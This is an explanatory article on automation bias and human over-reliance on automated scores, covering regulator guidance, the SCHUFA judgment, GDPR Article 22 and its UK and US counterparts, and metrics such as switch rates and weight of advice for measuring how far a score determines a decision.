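# Automation bias and over-reliance on automated scores: when a human decision rests solely or predominantly on a machine's output

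## Automated scores, human decisions and automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output instead of seeking and weighing other information. The term comes from research on aircraft cockpits, but the same concern now applies to decisions about loans, jobs, benefits, bail and medical treatment. A person often signs these decisions after seeing an automated score, meaning a number, category, ranking or recommendation that a system produces about the case. The signature doesn't show whether that person, the reviewer, weighed the whole file or passed the score on unchanged.

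The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, has called on businesses to review how they use automated decisions in recruitment. It did so in *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process*, a statement of 31 March 2026. A case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a recruiting manager who can see each candidate's answers and overall rating (red, amber or green). The manager has been trained to review every score, but in practice looks at the greens first, reviews some of the ambers, and glances at the reds before rejecting them.

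The manager had the answers on screen, had the training, and clicked the button, but these facts don't show whether the manager made a decision about the candidates rated red. They would be equally true of a manager who read a weak application and agreed with the rating, and of one who saw the colour and moved on. The two would act differently only if a candidate with good answers was rated red, when the first would progress the candidate and the second would not. The ICO concluded that the manager in its example had "rubber-stamped" the rejections. It contrasts the case with a recruiter who goes through all the scores and responses, looks at other material such as CVs, and then decides on each candidate, although the manager and the recruiter could reject exactly the same applicants in a given week.

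The case study illustrates a pattern but does not measure it. It comes from the ICO's report *Recruitment rewired*, whose evidence came from voluntary engagement with employers rather than an audit or investigation.

### A scale of reliance

Decisions that involve an automated score fall along a scale, according to how much the rest of the file can change the outcome.

| Position | How the outcome comes about | What could save a "red" candidate |
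|---|---|---|
| Fully automated | The system applies a rule and nobody looks first | Nothing in the file beyond what the system scores |
| Sole reliance | A person signs, and the decision follows the score whatever the rest of the file says | Nothing, although someone could have read the file |
| Predominant reliance | Other information can count, but the score outweighs it or usually settles the outcome | Unusually strong evidence |
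| Score as one factor | The reviewer weighs the score with everything else | Ordinary good evidence, such as relevant experience |
| No reliance | The reviewer never sees the score, or disregards it | The file alone decides |

The case in the top row is common enough that the ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) describes it for applicants. A system searches for certain words, skills or qualifications, and a score below a set threshold can mean rejection before any recruiter looks at the application.

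Relying predominantly on a machine's output differs little in practice from relying on it solely. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, takes this view in its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). If an operator accepts an output as valid primarily because a machine produced it, the process becomes in effect automated. Some writers call this "quasi-automation".

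Intermediate cases are harder to classify. In 2017 Durham Constabulary, an English police force, introduced a tool that sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers had the final say over custody or rehabilitation, but according to the EDPS they frequently followed the tool. They may have relied predominantly on its output, or they may have weighed each case and mostly reached the same conclusion.

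Each decision has its own position on the scale, even when the employer and the tool are the same. The recruiting manager may, on the same afternoon, treat the rating as one factor for the greens and as the only factor for the reds. A tool's intended design also doesn't determine how managers use it. Most employers told the ICO that their tools only supported decisions, yet the regulator frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to review the scores or answers of lower-scoring candidates. Legal thresholds on this scale vary by jurisdiction.

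### Omission and commission

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as the tendency "to overly rely on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information". The word "overly" makes the bias a mistake by definition. It is clearer to use "automation bias" for a way of reaching decisions, which often produces the right answer because the output is often right, and "over-reliance" for following an automated output that is wrong when the reviewer should have departed from it.

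Researchers divide the resulting errors into two kinds. An omission error occurs when people miss a problem because the automated aid did not detect it. A commission error occurs when people follow an automated directive without checking it against other available information, or despite contrary indications. The psychologist Linda Skitka gives these definitions in *Automation*, the final report of a research programme for NASA.

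Her laboratory task separated omission errors from commission errors. Students at a computer tracked a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges, and an automated aid announced events and recommended actions. A few times, a gauge entered its red zone and the aid didn't announce it, so a student who did nothing made an omission error. At other times, the aid recommended an action that the instruments contradicted. The students knew that the instruments were always accurate and the aid was not, so following the aid counted as a commission error.

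In hiring, a manager makes a commission error by rejecting a red-rated candidate whose answers meet the criteria. An omission error might be failing to check a forged qualification because the tool did not flag it and rated the candidate green. Research on scored decisions focuses mostly on commission errors. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, observe that the literature often describes over-reliance only in terms of commission errors. Omission errors are probably harder to find in records because a missing warning leaves nothing for an auditor to search for.

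### Complacency, trust, anchoring and algorithm aversion

Several neighbouring ideas are easy to confuse with automation bias.

Complacency is a failure of monitoring. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explain in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) that it arises when a person's manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. An operator who stops checking a dial while busy elsewhere is complacent. Automation bias can occur without competing tasks, for example when a manager is reviewing a single file with a colour-coded score at the top. Complacency and automation bias overlap most in omission errors.

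Trust is an attitude, while reliance is a behaviour. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve one's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. They argue that beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour only when circumstances allow. An operator may trust a system but have no time to engage it. A person may also have to rely on a system they trust little, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of how researchers measure reliance. Asking managers whether they trust the rating tool is therefore a poor way to learn how much they rely on it.

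Anchoring is the disproportionate influence of whatever information comes first, whether or not it is accurate or relevant, and it can occur without a machine. It shows most clearly in estimates on a continuous scale. A pathologist who would have put the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample at 40% might say 50% after seeing a prediction of 60%, without having accepted the prediction. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) treat anchoring on machine advice as closely tied to automation bias, and cite work that classes it as one facet of the bias. The distinction still matters for scored decisions because a reviewer can depart from a score and still be influenced by it.

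Algorithm aversion is the opposite of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, describe it as trusting an algorithm's opinion less than a human's even when the algorithm is shown to be more accurate. It typically leads to under-reliance, where people reject a correct automated output. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a paper on military decision-making, argues that aversion can be as harmful as automation bias in practice. Laux and Ruschemeier leave open how the two tendencies interact and whether they ever cancel out.

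### From the cockpit to the case file

Skitka developed the concept of automation bias in the 1990s with Kathleen Mosier, a researcher at NASA's Ames Research Center. Airlines and safety agencies had automated flight systems because so many accidents involved human error. Skitka and Mosier suspected that these aids removed some errors but created opportunities for new ones. At the time, Skitka also named medical diagnosis and nuclear power as fields moving toward similar automation.

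In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished three failures in the use of automation. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, and disuse is its neglect or underuse, which they blamed largely on false alarms. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate functions without due regard for the effect on human performance and leave the operator with whatever remains. Abuse describes the recruiting manager's situation fairly well. If an employer buys a tool to cope with thousands of applications and then assigns one person to confirm the results, the employer is partly responsible when that person gives the reds only a glance.

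Accidents made the research urgent. Lee and See describe how the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* drifted off course for 24 hours after its automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship ran aground. They contrast this with paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

Until 2010, researchers had mostly studied complacency and automation bias separately. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* combined the two literatures in a single model based on attention. Laux and Ruschemeier report that psychologists still understand automation bias primarily as misplaced attention. Automation bias is also the only cognitive bias that the EU's AI Act names, in its article on human oversight.

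### Why reviewers follow the score

The simplest explanation is effort, since reading an application takes minutes and a colour-coded score can be read at a glance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the human preference for mental shortcuts as a strong predictor of automation bias. Ibrahim and colleagues add that people have limited time and mental capacity, and may default to a system's output when a task demands more than they can process. Such shortcuts are often useful.

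Some people look at the contrary evidence and follow the machine anyway, so effort does not explain everything. According to Skitka, people may cut the analysis short and never seek other information, or they may notice it and discount it in favour of the automated source. She designed several scenario studies to separate these possibilities, giving automated and non-automated information equal prominence. The difference matters in practice because making the manager open every red file would help with the first problem but do little for the second.

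This discounting suggests that people see the machine as an authority. According to the EDPS, operators defer to a system when it performs difficult calculations or works on specialised data that they feel unqualified to question. Self-confidence also seems to matter. In a study of pathologists, Rosbach and colleagues found that those with more experience and more confidence in their unaided judgement depended less on the system.

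Reviewers can share the blame with the system if they follow a bad score, but the mistake is theirs alone if they override a good one. The EDPS reports that operators may hesitate to override a recommendation because they fear the consequences if it later proves correct. Ibrahim and colleagues, however, describe over-reliance as typically unintended, with no wish to offload responsibility. Both can be true of different people. But an official who follows the score to stay out of trouble does so deliberately, and a training course on cognitive bias would probably not change that behaviour.

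The evidence on time pressure is mixed. In theory, a hurried reviewer has less spare capacity and so relies more on the score. Rosbach and colleagues cite one earlier study that found more dependence on automation under time constraints and another that found less. In their own experiment, a time limit did not make pathologists abandon correct judgements more often, but it did increase their reliance on the system and the size of the resulting errors.

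Finally, reviewers of a good system get little practice in catching its errors. A manager who checks a hundred red files and finds nothing wrong learns that checking is not worth the effort. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Any particular wrong output from a better system is therefore more likely to get through, but the system also produces fewer wrong outputs, so it does not necessarily do more harm overall.

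### Heavy reliance, excessive reliance and mere agreement

Suppose a score is right in 95 cases out of 100, a reviewer working alone would be right in 80, and nothing in the files or the reviewer's own opinion helps identify the five wrong scores. A reviewer who always follows the score gets 95 cases right, and any departure from it would be expected to reduce that number. Complete reliance on the score is therefore reasonable on grounds of accuracy.

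Definitions of excessive reliance differ on this example. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), a study of decision support in industry, lists several signs of it, one of which is an acceptance rate above the system's accuracy. A reviewer who accepts every score from a system that is 95% accurate would show that sign. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines over-reliance as following the system more often than a rational decision-maker with the same information would. The second definition suits this example better, because rejecting 5% of scores at random to match the system's accuracy would mostly mean rejecting correct ones.

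Even a correct rejection is a problem if no human made it and the law promises a human decision. Some decisions also have no agreed correct answer, or ground truth, against which to check the score. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of fairness in hiring, where the standard differs between the tool's provider, the employer and the courts.

Agreement with a score does not prove reliance on it. A manager who rejects every candidate rated red may be relying on the rating completely or not at all, since the manager might have rejected the same candidates without it. Guo and colleagues therefore define reliance only for cases where the human's own recommendation differs from the system's. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) applies the same restriction, because nobody can infer reliance from the outcome when a person's initial decision matches the advice.

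Telling these apart requires either a record of the reviewer's own answer before the score appears or a way of varying the score while the file stays the same. The manager in the ICO's example sees the rating and the answers together, so the final decisions alone don't show what the manager thought before seeing the rating. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that a single decision will rarely be enough to demonstrate automation bias, and suggest that experts examine the conditions of review, including the time stamps on decisions. If a log showed that the manager spent four minutes on each green file and three seconds on each red one, it would be fairly good evidence that nobody had read the answers in the red files, though it would not prove that any particular rejection was wrong.

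## How laws and courts separate sole from partial reliance

Some laws separate sole from partial reliance by what the reviewer did, some by how much the score counted, and some by whether the reviewer had the power to decide differently. A log showing that a reviewer spent three seconds on each refused file would therefore be strong evidence under some laws and nearly irrelevant under others.

Suppose a lender buys credit scores from an outside agency. Its staff open each application, see the score, and sign the approval or refusal. They refuse 98 of every 100 applicants who score below the lender's cut-off. Nobody outside the lender knows whether the staff read the rest of the file, or whether they are free to approve a loan despite a low score.

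### Article 22 and the token gesture

Article 22(1) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people a right to avoid decisions "based solely on automated processing". The right applies only to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on the person. Automated processing includes profiling, such as credit scoring, in which a system uses personal data to evaluate characteristics like a person's reliability or economic situation.

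The article grants a right, but the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) treats it as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it (*OQ v Land Hessen*, 2023, known as the SCHUFA judgment). An organisation may still automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents.

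If "solely" is read literally, the lender could avoid Article 22 by having someone sign off on the decision. The EU's data protection regulators rejected that reading in joint guidelines. Under the guidelines, an organisation cannot escape the article "by fabricating human involvement", and its oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". Both passages are quoted in *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document from the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens.

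The signature alone therefore doesn't help the lender. A regulator would ask whether staff considered the relevant data and whether they could have changed the result. But the guidelines don't specify how much consideration is enough, and the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens acknowledges that nobody has yet fully defined what makes human intervention meaningful.

### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA is a private German company that scores consumers' creditworthiness and sells the results. A lender refused a loan to a consumer, known in the case as OQ, after SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and for the deletion of entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that its partners made the lending decisions.

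The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint, and OQ appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court thought the score normally determined whether and how a lender would contract with someone. In October 2021 it asked the CJEU whether an agency's automated calculation of a person's ability to repay is itself a solely automated decision if the lender that receives the result "draws strongly" on it.

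The CJEU worked through the three conditions in Article 22(1): a decision, based solely on automated processing, with legal or similarly significant effects.

The GDPR does not define "decision", but its preamble says that a decision may include a "measure" and gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The court concluded from this that the concept is broad enough to cover the result of a creditworthiness calculation.

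The court dealt with "solely" in a single paragraph, finding the condition met because all parties accepted that SCHUFA's activity was profiling. Much of the outcome depends on the court applying "solely" to the agency's calculation, in which no human takes part, and not to the bank's handling of the application. The court therefore did not need to examine whether a bank employee had read OQ's file.

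The CJEU considered the bank's behaviour only under the third condition, the effect on the person. The Wiesbaden court had found that an insufficient score led a bank to refuse a consumer's loan application "in almost all cases". The CJEU accepted that finding and held that such a score affects the person at least significantly. Where a score plays a "determining role" in granting credit, producing it is itself a decision under Article 22(1).

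The court supported this reading by pointing to a gap in protection that would otherwise arise. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency could treat its score as mere preparation and avoid Article 22. People subject to automated decisions have a right to meaningful information about the logic involved, but OQ could not have claimed it from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have made the decision. Claiming it from the bank would not have helped either, because a bank generally doesn't know how the agency calculates the score.

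The ruling allowed SCHUFA's credit scoring only if one of the three exceptions applied. The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to check whether German law provided one. That court had serious doubts because the provision in question regulates the use of scores, not their production.

For the lender with the 98 refusals, the agency's score is very likely a decision under Article 22, because a 98% refusal rate is hard to distinguish from "almost all cases". The lender's own position is less clear. The CJEU only assumed, without ruling, that the bank's act might also fall under Article 22. A regulator who wanted to challenge the signed refusals would have to argue that the human sign-off was only a token gesture.

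The answer could also change if the lender calculated its own scores. The ruling covers a score that an agency sends to a third party, and the court was worried about a gap that arose when three parties were involved. A lender that builds its own model knows how it works and deals directly with the applicant, so the applicant can ask the lender about the score. The court's broad concept of a decision might still cover such a score, but the argument about a gap would be much weaker.

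The court gave no figure for "draws strongly", so it is unclear whether a lender that refuses 70% of low scorers would meet the test. The finding also concerned only low scores, which leaves open how the test applies to higher ones. A bank may refuse nearly everyone below a cut-off because of their score, but weigh the score alongside income, existing debts and the purpose of the loan for everyone above it.

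The evidence was also weaker than the wording suggests, because a high refusal rate shows that banks agreed with the score but not necessarily that they relied on it. The CJEU accepted the national court's finding, as it normally does in such references, and did not test whether banks would have refused the same people without the score.

### Whether a score is a decision

SCHUFA's defence has some merit. In *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), Nathan Genicot accepts that strictly speaking the company decides nothing about anyone, since it grants no loans and has no contract with the consumers it scores. But he welcomes the ruling because he thinks scoring someone very often amounts to a decision.

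His main objection is that, in practice, whether a score is a decision under the judgment would depend on what the buyer does with it. One bank might use a score of 85 as its only criterion, while another might treat the same score as one factor among many. The agency would have made a decision in the first case but not the second, although it did the same thing in both.

This is awkward because the GDPR requires organisations to tell people about automated decisions before processing their data, so the agency would have to know in advance how each customer will use the score. Genicot doubts that it can, particularly since landlords, employers and insurers also use credit scores. He suggests treating every credit agency score as a decision. He points to the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires agencies to disclose scores to consumers, along with the key factors that lowered them,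 however the scores are later used.

That solution would make the law easier to apply, but it would abandon the distinction between sole and partial reliance for this type of score. An agency would have the same duties whether a bank followed the score blindly or barely looked at it. This seems acceptable for a right to information, because a person has an interest in a correct score either way. It is harder to justify for a prohibition, which would then cover scores that no lender relies on heavily.

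### The proposed change to Article 22

EU legislators are now revising Article 22. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU data and privacy law. Its recital on the article (an explanatory paragraph in the preamble) described solely automated decisions as "allowed when specific conditions are met". This wording would have presented the article as a conditional permission, whereas the CJEU reads it as a prohibition with exceptions.

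The recital also addressed the contract exception. A lender that automates its refusals may claim that automation is necessary for entering into loan contracts, and an applicant can reply that a human could have decided instead. The Commission wanted to remove that reply. Under its wording, the fact that a human could also take the decision would not prevent the organisation from automating it. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a February draft that marks changes against the Commission's version, reproduces that wording.

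The Council, which represents the member states, has since dropped the proposal to weaken Article 22 from its first compromise text and then introduced a narrower version. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the removal in its March statement *The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The Council's presidency introduced the narrower version in April. According to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), this text kept the prohibition and its limited exemptions, and only the recital would clarify that automation can be necessary for a contract even if it is not the only way to decide. The recital in the *EU Council Omnibus Third Compromise text May 27 2026* (2026) starts from the right not to be subject to such automated decisions and adds that an organisation choosing between equally effective automated methods should use the less intrusive one.

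The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 21 October 2026). Negotiations between the institutions can start once the European Parliament has settled its own position (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*), which it expects to do in February 2027 (Cornelißen, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). As of December 2026, Article 22 therefore still has its original wording.

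These drafts change when a lender may automate a decision, but none redefines "solely", so they leave open how to recognise an automated decision. They could still affect how lenders behave, because a lender that can rely confidently on the contract exception has less reason to stage a human review. It would still have to provide human intervention to an applicant who requests it.

### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

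The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten its rules on solely automated decisions. Under Article 22A, which Parliament added through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The UK statute now includes the word "meaningful", which in the EU comes from regulators' guidelines.

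Section 50A of the *Data Protection Act 2018*, fully in force since 5 February 2026, applies the same test of human involvement to police and other law enforcement bodies, but only for decisions with an adverse effect. Durham Constabulary's officers, who had the final say but frequently followed their risk tool, would now face this test if a suspect lost the chance of rehabilitation because of a high-risk label. Ministers can make regulations specifying when human involvement does or does not count as meaningful.

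The *Data Protection Act 2018* also requires anyone assessing human involvement to consider "the extent to which the decision is reached by means of profiling", as does the general regime. The assessor must therefore consider how much the score contributed to the decision as well as what role the human played, but the law doesn't say how much profiling is too much.

The ICO published its interpretation on 31 March 2026 as draft guidance, and it was still a draft in June. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a human should:

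- assess and review the decision at a point where this can have an actual impact on the outcome;
- have the ability to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The list is not exhaustive, and the human should apply it to every decision about a person, so occasional spot checks are not enough. If a supervisor at the lender examined one refusal in 20, they would have played no part in the other 19. The ICO also expects organisations to record how the human took part.

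Human involvement counts only if it happens before the organisation applies the decision, while a change is still possible. In one of the ICO's examples, a bank's system profiles customers and automatically decides whether to offer them a higher credit limit. A human looks at a case only if the customer challenges the result. The ICO classifies this as solely automated because a review on appeal comes too late to count as involvement in the original decision. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count either.

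In another example from the draft, a clocking-in system flags an employee for repeated lateness, and a human resources manager reviews the data and issues a warning. The ICO regards the manager's involvement as meaningful even though the manager agreed with the system. So "actual impact" cannot require the reviewer to reach a different result from the system. The phrase is more naturally read as requiring a review that could have changed the result.

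The lender's case is harder than the lateness case. A manager can check arrival times against a rota or a medical appointment, but a loan officer may not be able to reconstruct how a credit score combines many pieces of information. The ICO justifies the profiling duty on the grounds that profiling is often complex and reviewers may struggle to explain or challenge the outcome. Staff who see only a number and a cut-off would probably fail the test. They would have a better chance if they could compare the main reasons for the score with the application, even if they still refused 98 of the 100.

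A regulator would therefore need facts about the lender's staff that it can't get from the refusal rate. The ICO gathered such facts about recruiters who reviewed red-rated candidates.

### The Dutch guidance on intervention

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens goes into more detail about the conditions in which reviewers work. It circulated a document for comment in March 2025 and planned to publish a revision later that year. The document contains questions about the human, the technology and its design, the process, and governance. The authority stresses that these are not a checklist, because not every question fits every process.

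The regulator's starting point is that reviewers must be able to consider all the data relevant to a decision, including any the algorithm never received. An algorithm might treat an unusually large amount as a sign of fraud when a person would see a misplaced comma. If reviewers cannot make such judgements, the decision could still count as solely automated. At the lender, an employee who noticed that a recorded debt belonged to someone with a similar name would need a way to act on it.

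The Dutch regulator wants reviewers to depart from the algorithm when necessary, and doesn't consider formal authority to do so enough. It gives the example of a manager who receives an automated alert about an underperforming employee and immediately sees that it concerns the wrong person, but has never been told how to correct it. Fear of punishment for a wrong override can also keep reviewers from making corrections.

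The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens considers human intervention less meaningful when it consists only of checking a finished output, because the algorithm has then essentially made the decision already. It accepts that a thorough human analysis at that stage can still be meaningful. By this standard, the loan officer's review is less likely to be meaningful because it starts with a score and a cut-off already on the screen. The officer would have more to do if the algorithm supplied a few separate facts about repayment history and left the conclusion to the officer.

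The document sets no minimum time per case because the right amount depends on the decision. It recommends checking how many cases reviewers handle in a day and whether they have targets. It also suggests counting how often they reject the algorithm's outcome, but only as a starting point for further investigation. Two overrides in 100 would therefore be a reason to look more closely at the lender's reviews, but not enough to judge them.

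The Dutch and British regulators agree on most points, but their texts have different legal force. The ICO interprets a statute that contains the phrase "meaningful human involvement". The Dutch authority gives practical advice on the unchanged EU wording, drawing on the joint guidelines, academic literature, some court decisions and its own staff's experience.

### Three American definitions

US legislators and regulators have mostly tried to define how much influence a tool must have before a law applies. Unlike Article 22, these laws usually impose duties such as audits and notices instead of prohibiting the decision.

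New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions in hiring and promotion. Under rules that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection adopted in 2023, a tool meets this description if the employer relies solely on its output, gives the output more weight than any other single criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgement.

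The rule on weight has odd results. Suppose an employer gives a score 30% of the weight and five other criteria 14% each. The law applies because the score has the greatest weight, although the other criteria together can easily outweigh it. If another employer gives the score 33%, a work test 33% and an interview 34%, the law does not apply on this ground because the interview weighs more, even though the score has slightly more influence than at the first employer. Where a human forms an overall impression, there may be no weights to compare.

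If the city's wording applied to loans, the lender's use of the score would probably meet it. Two approvals in 100 suggest that staff consider something besides the score, so they may not rely on it solely. But the score would almost certainly outweigh any other single criterion, unless staff could show that they were responding to something else in the file. If a cut-off forced staff to refuse applicants they would otherwise have accepted, the lender would also be using the score to overrule their judgement.

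California's privacy regulations, which took effect in January 2026, cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. They define "substantially replaces" as using the output to make a decision without human involvement, so the test is whether a human was involved rather than how much weight the output carried. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision.

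An earlier draft of the Californian rules also covered technology that "substantially facilitated" human decisions, for example when a score was a key factor in them. The California Privacy Protection Agency dropped this in 2025. A lender whose staff properly analyse each score and file therefore falls outside the final definition, even if the score is the most important thing they consider. Many loan files would be exempt anyway, because California's privacy law does not cover personal data already subject to the federal financial privacy act. Businesses that already use covered technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

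Colorado set a much lower threshold in the AI act it passed in 2024. The act applied when an AI system made a consequential decision or was a "substantial factor" in one. A factor was substantial if an AI system generated it, it assisted in making the decision, and it could alter the outcome. The lender's score would qualify, even if the reviewer were diligent and had full authority. So would a score that changed the result for one applicant in 50. In 2025 Colorado's legislature postponed the act's start, and its terms have remained in dispute, so the 2024 wording shows how legislators can draft such a test but may not reflect current Colorado law.

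### Procedure, weight and power

The tests differ in the facts that a regulator or court would have to establish about the lender.

| Test | What it mainly turns on | Result for the lender |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22(1), as regulators read it | Procedure and the reviewer's power | Open until someone examines how staff work |
| SCHUFA judgment | Weight of the score in the lender's decisions | The agency's score is very likely a decision |
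| UK Article 22A and the ICO's draft | Procedure and power, with weight entering through profiling | Open, but a bare number and a cut-off would probably fail |
| New York City's 2023 rules | Weight, including whether the score overrules people | Probably met, if the rules covered loans |
| California's regulations | Procedure and power | Open; careful analysis by authorised staff avoids the rules |
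| Colorado's 2024 definition | Weight, at a very low threshold | Met |

These approaches can lead to opposite conclusions about the same case. A loan officer might study every application for ten minutes, have full authority, and still refuse 98 of every 100 low scorers because their files show serious debts. Under the British and Californian tests, this is a human decision. Under SCHUFA, the agency has probably made a decision too, because a low score is almost always followed by a refusal.

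Conversely, if a careless officer approved every fifth low scorer at random without opening the files, the refusal rate for low scorers would fall to 80%, and the argument that the lender "draws strongly" on the score would weaken. The applicants would be no better off, since nobody would have considered their circumstances. The British and Californian tests would still treat these decisions as automated.

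If the officer reads each file carefully but the software blocks any approval below the cut-off, the review fails the ICO's criteria and the Californian definition, even if a time log shows real effort, because the officer cannot change the result. New York's wording would also apply, because the score overrules the officer's conclusion.

Tests of how much weight a score carried are harder to satisfy with paperwork. A lender can write a training course, let its staff override the score and record that they reviewed each file, without changing a single refusal. Regulators and courts can check whether such records reflect meaningful review, as the Amsterdam Court of Appeal did in 2023 in a dispute between Uber and its drivers. But proving how much weight a score carried requires establishing what the staff would have decided if the score had been different or absent, and none of these laws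 specifies how to do that.

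## Measuring how far a score determines the decision

The most direct way to find out what staff would have decided without a score is to ask them before they see it. Suppose officers in a benefits office read 1,000 files and record a yes or a no for each. The system then shows its own yes or no, and the officers make their final decisions. In 800 files the officer's first judgement matches the score, and the officer keeps to it. In the 200 files where they differ, the officers switch to the score in 164 and keep their own view in 36.

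These figures show how far the score influenced the decisions. Whether it was right is a separate question.

### Agreement, override and switch rates

Three ratios summarise the officers' record: the agreement rate, the switch rate and the override rate. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), a study of how people use AI advice, formally defines the first two under the names "agreement fraction" and "switch fraction". The override rate is 100% minus the agreement rate.

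- Agreement rate: final decisions that match the score, divided by all decisions. Here, 964 / 1,000 = 96.4%.
- Override rate: final decisions that depart from the score, divided by all decisions. Here, 36 / 1,000 = 3.6%.
- Switch rate: moves to the score, divided by the cases where the first judgement and the score differed. Here, 164 / 200 = 82%.

An office can calculate the agreement and override rates from its ordinary records, because it needs only the scores and the final decisions. The switch rate also requires the first judgements. Without them, three very different offices can have the same agreement and override rates and be impossible to tell apart.

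| | First judgement and score differ | Officers switch | Officers override | Override rate | Switch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office A | 36 files | 0 | 36 | 3.6% | 0% |
| Office B (the example) | 200 files | 164 | 36 | 3.6% | 82% |
| Office C | 500 files | 464 | 36 | 3.6% | 92.8% |

Officers in Office A agreed with the score most of the time and never abandoned their own view to follow it. Officers in Office C abandoned theirs in almost half of all files.

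### Removing the officers and removing the score

In the example, 36 outcomes would change if the office removed the officers and decided by the score alone, and 164 would change if it removed the score and kept the first judgements.

If removing the officers changes none of the results, that is consistent with decisions resting "solely" on the score. The 36 overrides show that decisions in this office did not always follow the score, but they don't show that officers read the files, since overriding 36 files at random would produce the same number. An override rate of zero would not prove sole reliance, because careful officers might agree with a good score every time.

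Removing the score helps show whether decisions rest predominantly on it. The 164 changed outcomes are 16.4% of all files, but 82% of the files where the officer and the score disagreed. The first percentage is the share of applicants the score affected. The second is how often the score prevailed in a disagreement, which is a better measure of predominant reliance because a factor's weight can be seen only when other factors favour a different outcome.

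The override rate is the percentage of outcomes that would change if the officers were removed. It contains no information about how many would change if the score were removed. Removing the officers would change 36 outcomes in each of the three offices, while removing the score would change none in Office A, 164 in Office B and 464 in Office C.

In the 800 files where the officer's view and the score agreed from the start, removing either one doesn't change the outcome, because the other was enough to produce it. The counterfactuals therefore don't show whether an officer who saw a matching score straight away would have read the file.

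Some officers might have changed their minds on a second look even without a score, so the 164 may overstate the score's effect. A comparison group that reconsidered its files without seeing a score would show by how much. The office should also calculate each rate separately for yes and no scores. If all 36 overrides turned a yes into a no, then officers approved no applicant whom the system had rejected, and the overall override rate of 3.6% would not show this.

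Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, measure the human's share of the outcome by how much uncertainty about the decision remains once someone knows the score. Where the human has the last word, their formula reduces to:

human share = H(decision | score) / H(decision)

H is entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. The share is 0 if the score fully determines the decision and 1 if the decision is independent of it. If the benefits system's output is yes for 500 files and no for 500, and the officers override 18 of each, the share is about 0.22. This is well above the override rate of 3.6% because even rare overrides leave an observer noticeably less sure of any one outcome. The formula uses only the scores and the final decisions, so all three offices would get the same 0.22 if their scores and overrides had this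 split. It would also count random overrides as a human contribution.

Douer and Meyer describe an older measure that sets an agent's responsibility at 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of changes to the situation that would make the agent's action decisive. An officer with the final say has N = 0 in every file, and so gets the maximum of 1 even when signing a file without reading it. The measure captures formal power, which the British and Dutch regulators require but do not consider enough.

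### Weight of advice

Many scores are numbers, and a reviewer can move part of the way towards a number. Researchers measure this with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

If an officer first puts a claimant's risk at 40, sees advice of 80 and settles on 70, the weight is (70 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 0.75, meaning the officer moved three quarters of the way to the advice. A weight of 0 means the officer did not move, and a weight of 1 means the officer fully adopted the advice. A negative weight means the officer moved away from the advice, and a weight above 1 means the officer went past it.

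The switch rate is a special case of this formula. If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, the weight in each of the 200 contested files is either 1 (a switch) or 0 (an override), and the average is the switch rate, 0.82. In the other 800 files the formula divides zero by zero, so the weight is undefined.

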